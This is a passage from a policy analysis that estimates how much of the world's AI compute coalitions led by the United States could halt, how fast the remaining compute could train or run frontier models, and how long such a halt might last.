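Each government could also stop its own systems and keep them off only as long as the other did the same. Nuclear testing is a precedent. The United States stopped test explosions in 1992 and China in 1996. Both signed the treaty banning them but never ratified it, and it has never come into force. Each still kept to its own moratorium for decades, though American officials have accused China of conducting small secret tests.

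This arrangement avoids several Chinese objections. Beijing would not have to accept American inspectors or sign rules Washington had written. It could present the stop as its own decision, as it did after Fukushima. It could also restart within hours if the United States cheated, so it would risk less than under a treaty that was hard to leave.

China would need to see the United States stop first or on the same day. Each side could begin with a three-day stop and renew it for as long as the other's large data centers appeared idle. Satellite images and intelligence on power use and network traffic could suggest that the data centers were idle but not prove it. The main weakness of the comparison with nuclear testing is that nuclear explosions are far easier to detect than training runs.

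Parallel action is probably the most realistic form of cooperation for a halt of a few weeks, because it requires the least trust and paperwork. It would work better for stopping training than for stopping the use of existing models. The Chinese government could enforce the halt on companies about as well as it could under an agreement. The weak point would be secret government projects, which would worry Beijing as much as Washington. Either government might keep one running as insurance against the other, and after a month or two each would have good reason to suspect the other of doing so.

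## What compute outside the coalition could do during a halt

The United States alone could stop about 72% of the world's AI compute. With its allies and the countries that host data centers, it could stop about 90%. But in theory, the remaining 10% could repeat the largest known training run in about three days. What it could do in practice depends on where the chips are, what they are already being used for and how long the halt lasts.

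### How much each coalition would cover

The table divides a world total of about 50 million H100e by location, using Epoch AI's customs data. "Close allies" are Europe, Canada, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and Australia. "Hosts" are the Gulf states, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and India.

| Coalition | Covered by location | Covered if American owners also obey abroad | Left outside (H100e) | Main assumptions |
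|---|---|---|---|---|
| US alone | 72% | 78% | 11 to 14 million | The US share since 2022 still holds. American firms own another 6% abroad |
| US and close allies | 84% | 87% | 6.5 to 8 million | Allies have two thirds of the compute outside the US and China. American firms own half of the hosts' chips |
| US, allies and hosts | 90% | 90% | 5 million | Only China and a few small holders refuse. American firms own almost no AI chips in China |
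| US, allies, hosts and China | Over 99% | Over 99% | Under 0.5 million | Beijing reaches every site, and Russia and a few others refuse |

The split between allies and hosts is the weakest part of the estimate. Malaysia has perhaps one million H100e and the Gulf had about 200,000 before Stargate UAE, so three million for all the hosts seems generous. But that leaves six million for the allies, and known sites account for little of it. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) finds that all of Europe's major reported AI data centers together seem to have less computing power than a single site in New Carlisle, Indiana, which Epoch AI puts at roughly 700,000 H100e. Australia, Italy and South Korea have no major known sites in operation. Either the allies' chips are mostly in smaller data centers, or the hosts have more than they seem to. If the hosts had six million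 and the allies three, the United States and its allies would cover only 78% by location, though the total including the hosts would still be 90%.

China's 10% share of AI compute is an average since 2022. If China now has the equivalent of 3 to 3.5 million H100s, a coalition of all other countries would cover 93% or 94% of AI compute.

Counting compute by owner helps most when the United States acts alone. Five American companies owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and some of it was abroad. SpaceX's two Colossus sites had around 550,000 H100e at that date, just under 3% of the total. The cloud company CoreWeave has 850 megawatts of data centers, which would hold about 760,000 H100e, or 4%, if equipped like the ones OpenAI rents. These two companies bring American ownership to about 78%. Only 72% of the world's compute is located in the United States, so at least 6% would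 have to be American-owned and abroad. The location and ownership figures come from different datasets, and the ownership figures are a year old, so the true number could easily be 3% or 10%.

American ownership of chips helps less with state-backed projects. Projects that foreign governments support accounted for around 15% of Nvidia's AI sales in 2025, according to Epoch AI. Companies own most of these chips, but an American order wouldn't bind the foreign companies.

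### How fast the remainder could train a model

The time a training run takes is

$$t = \frac{C}{n\,s\,u}$$

where C is the number of operations in the run, n is the number of H100e, s is the speed of one H100 and u is the share of that speed the chips achieve. The table uses 10¹⁵ operations per second, about an H100's 16-bit speed, and a utilization of 40%. Training in 8-bit arithmetic could take half as long.

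| Compute | 5×10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP | 5×10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 81,000 H100e (Horinger) | 2 days | 36 days | 6 months |
| 200,000 H100e | 17 hours | 2 weeks | 10 weeks |
| 1 million H100e | 3.5 hours | 3 days | 2 weeks |
| 3 million H100e (low estimate for China) | 1 hour | 1 day | 5 days |

According to MIRI's draft agreement, the smallest run is about the size of the one used to train gpt-oss-120B, an open model that OpenAI released in 2025. The largest matches the run for xAI's Grok 4, which Epoch AI lists as the largest known. The middle column is probably the most relevant to a halt now. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Some of those models advanced the frontier.

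The danger from compute outside the coalition depends on how it compares with the size of a training run, not on its share of the world total. At the end of 2025, a coalition covering 99% of the world's AI compute would have left out 200,000 H100e, enough to train one of those Claude models in about two weeks. The world total has more than doubled this year, so the same coverage would now leave out about 500,000 H100e, enough to train one in six days.

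### Why the real times would be longer

Those times assume that every chip works on one run, but China's chips are far from being one cluster. Liang (2026) reports in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* that only three of more than 60 very large AI data centers running or under construction in July were in China. Horinger, probably one of the biggest Chinese sites, has about as much compute as Google's site at Papillion, Nebraska, which had the most compute of any site in the world in August 2024.

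Horinger is therefore a better guide than China's national total to what China could do in the first weeks. The estimate of 36 days is still optimistic, because Huawei's chips might not reach 40% utilization. At 20%, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take ten weeks, and one the size of Grok 4 would take almost a year. Outside China, a single refusal to halt could matter more than the national totals suggest. The first two buildings of Stargate UAE would give G42 three times Horinger's compute at a single site, if they open on schedule and G42 could run them without OpenAI and Oracle.

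The chips are also already in use, and Epoch AI finds that demand for model output is growing much faster than the capacity to supply it. A halt would make the shortage worse outside the coalition, because people who lost ChatGPT or Claude would turn to Chinese models, and Chinese companies would need chips to serve them. Those companies could still use their chips for training instead. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do together, so diverting chips from customers would probably cost them fairly little. If the Chinese government saw the halt as a chance to overtake the United States, it could compensate them for the lost revenue.

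Besides the final run, developers also need compute for experiments that show which methods are worth using at full scale. *My picture of the present in AI*, an online essay, estimates that better algorithms account for perhaps 60% to 80% of AI progress, and lists compute for experiments as one of the inputs. Copying a known method takes fewer experiments than finding a new one, so a country outside the coalition could reach the level at which the coalition stopped much more easily than it could go beyond it.

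### How many copies of a model could run

Running an existing model takes far fewer chips than training a new one, and the chips don't need to be in one place. Developers of the leading models don't publish the models' sizes, but a commenter on *My picture of the present in AI* guesses that Anthropic's Mythos has about 10 trillion parameters, of which perhaps 800 billion are active for each token. At one byte per parameter, one copy would need about 10 terabytes of memory.

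The commenter puts the memory of one rack of Nvidia's GB200 chips at 14 terabytes, enough for one copy with 4 terabytes to spare. Each rack has 72 chips, or about 180 H100e, so 100,000 H100e could keep about 560 copies loaded.

Each copy can serve many users at once. If the chips run at a tenth of their peak 8-bit speed and each token takes two operations per active parameter, their combined output is

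$$\frac{100{,}000 \times 2\times10^{15} \times 0.1}{2 \times 8\times10^{11}} \approx 12.5 \text{ million tokens per second}$$

At 20 tokens a second each, that is about 600,000 simultaneous conversations. Long tasks would reduce the number because the model has to keep its earlier work in memory. If each agent needed 40 gigabytes for this, the spare memory in a rack would hold 100 agents, and all the racks together would hold about 56,000. The true number depends heavily on the model's design, and the model's size is a guess, but tens of thousands of agents working around the clock is a reasonable order of magnitude for 100,000 H100e.

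That is about 3% of China's stock. Even the roughly 11,000 H100e that public sources show in Russia could hold about 60 copies. A smaller model would fit almost anywhere. The 16 H100s that MIRI's draft agreement would allow outside monitored facilities could hold a trillion-parameter model.

Measuring China's chips in H100e also understates what they could run. Each Nvidia H20 has 96 gigabytes of memory, so 146 of them could hold one copy of the 10-trillion-parameter model, and the 1.5 million that China bought legally could hold about 10,000 copies. Converting the same chips to H100e gives an estimate of only about 1,250 copies. The H20s would produce text more slowly than the number of copies suggests, because they calculate slowly, but a group that wanted to use a dangerous model for hacking might not care much about speed.

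Compute outside the coalition can run a dangerous model only if someone outside the coalition has the model's files. If the model exists only on an American company's servers, the company can stop it, and other countries will have no copy to run. If thieves have copied the model or its developer has published it, even a coalition covering 99% of compute would leave plenty outside to run it.

### How the answer changes with time

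New AI computing capacity has been growing about 2.5-fold a year. If the coalition stopped its own systems but kept selling chips, countries that refused to join would soon have much more compute than when the halt began. If it also stopped selling chips, compute in the Gulf and Southeast Asia would barely grow, because those regions don't make their own AI chips.

A cutoff of foreign chip sales would slow China much less. Epoch AI reported in early 2026 that Huawei had overtaken Nvidia as the leading source of AI computing power in China, at least by rated speed. Huawei is expected to produce 880,000 H100e this year, and the same output in 2027 would raise China's stock by about a quarter. Crawford (2026), in *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?*, relays a Reuters report that about 600,000 Nvidia H200s were in storage in Hong Kong, waiting for Beijing to let them into the mainland. A coalition couldn't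 stop Beijing from admitting them. With those chips and Huawei's output, China would have 4.5 to 5 million H100e after a year without foreign sales, compared with about 6 to 6.5 million at the 2026 pace. Output from smaller Chinese chipmakers would narrow that gap.

Better training methods could matter more than new chips. The table shows how long a hidden site with 10,000 H100e would need to match a model trained today with 10²⁶ FLOP, first at the threefold yearly improvement that MIRI cites and then at a slower rate:

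| Years into the halt | If methods improve 3-fold a year | If they improve 1.5-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 290 days | 290 days |
| 1 | 97 days | 193 days |
| 2 | 32 days | 129 days |
| 3 | 11 days | 86 days |

The slower column shows what might happen if the coalition's laboratories also stopped their research. Much of the world's progress in training methods comes from those laboratories, so developers elsewhere would have fewer published results to learn from. Nobody knows how large that effect would be. Running models has also become cheaper. Epoch AI finds that the cost of running a model at a fixed level of performance has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the task, though some of that comes from cheaper chips rather than better models.

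The compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, so a country that only matches last year's models is still behind. During a halt, the leading developers would stop advancing, so any progress outside the coalition would narrow the gap.

The time outsiders would need to reach the point where the coalition stopped is roughly the current gap divided by their speed during the halt as a fraction of their speed before it. Estimates of China's lag run from three to six months. In June, Bogaart and colleagues estimated that open-weight models, the best of which are Chinese, were four months behind closed ones. If Chinese developers kept their full speed, they would catch up in three to six months. Moonshot expects to take twice as long over each major model if it loses all its foreign compute. If the whole industry slowed that much, catching up would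 take six months to a year. Losing access to American models for distillation might add to that.

### What each coalition could sustain

The United States could halt particular systems for a few weeks on its own. Most frontier developers and the cloud companies they rent from are American, so a US government order would stop nearly all frontier training outside China, even though 28% of the world's compute is abroad. The government could also withdraw a model indefinitely if no one had copied it. Chinese developers would probably catch up about three months into a general halt to training, and pressure to end the halt would grow as customers and researchers moved to Europe or Asia.

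Adding close allies to the coalition gives developers fewer places to move to. It also brings in most of the companies that make advanced chips and the machines for producing them, so the coalition could stop sales more reliably. A halt could then realistically last three to six months, long enough to investigate an accident or strengthen safeguards. China would still be free to train AI models, and some of its developers would continue renting compute in Malaysia.

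The hosts add only about six percentage points of coverage. They matter mainly because Chinese firms rent at least as much compute abroad as smugglers had brought into China by the end of 2025. With the hosts' help, a halt on training might last six months to a year before China caught up, which is still a poor basis for a permanent ban. The halt would also do little against a dangerous model whose files were already in China, since even a small part of the country's compute could run it at scale.

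If China joined, the coalition could stop training for years. MIRI expects even a pact between only the United States and China to hold for a couple of years, and this coalition would include most of the places where another developer could find chips. Two or three years seems plausible if governments didn't restrict research. By then, better methods might let a hidden site of 10,000 H100e train a model as capable as today's best in weeks, so a longer halt would need restrictions on research or much better detection. Even with China, the coalition couldn't guarantee that people would stop using a published model. It could shut down public services offering the model and large sites running it, but a private copy might need only a couple of hundred chips.
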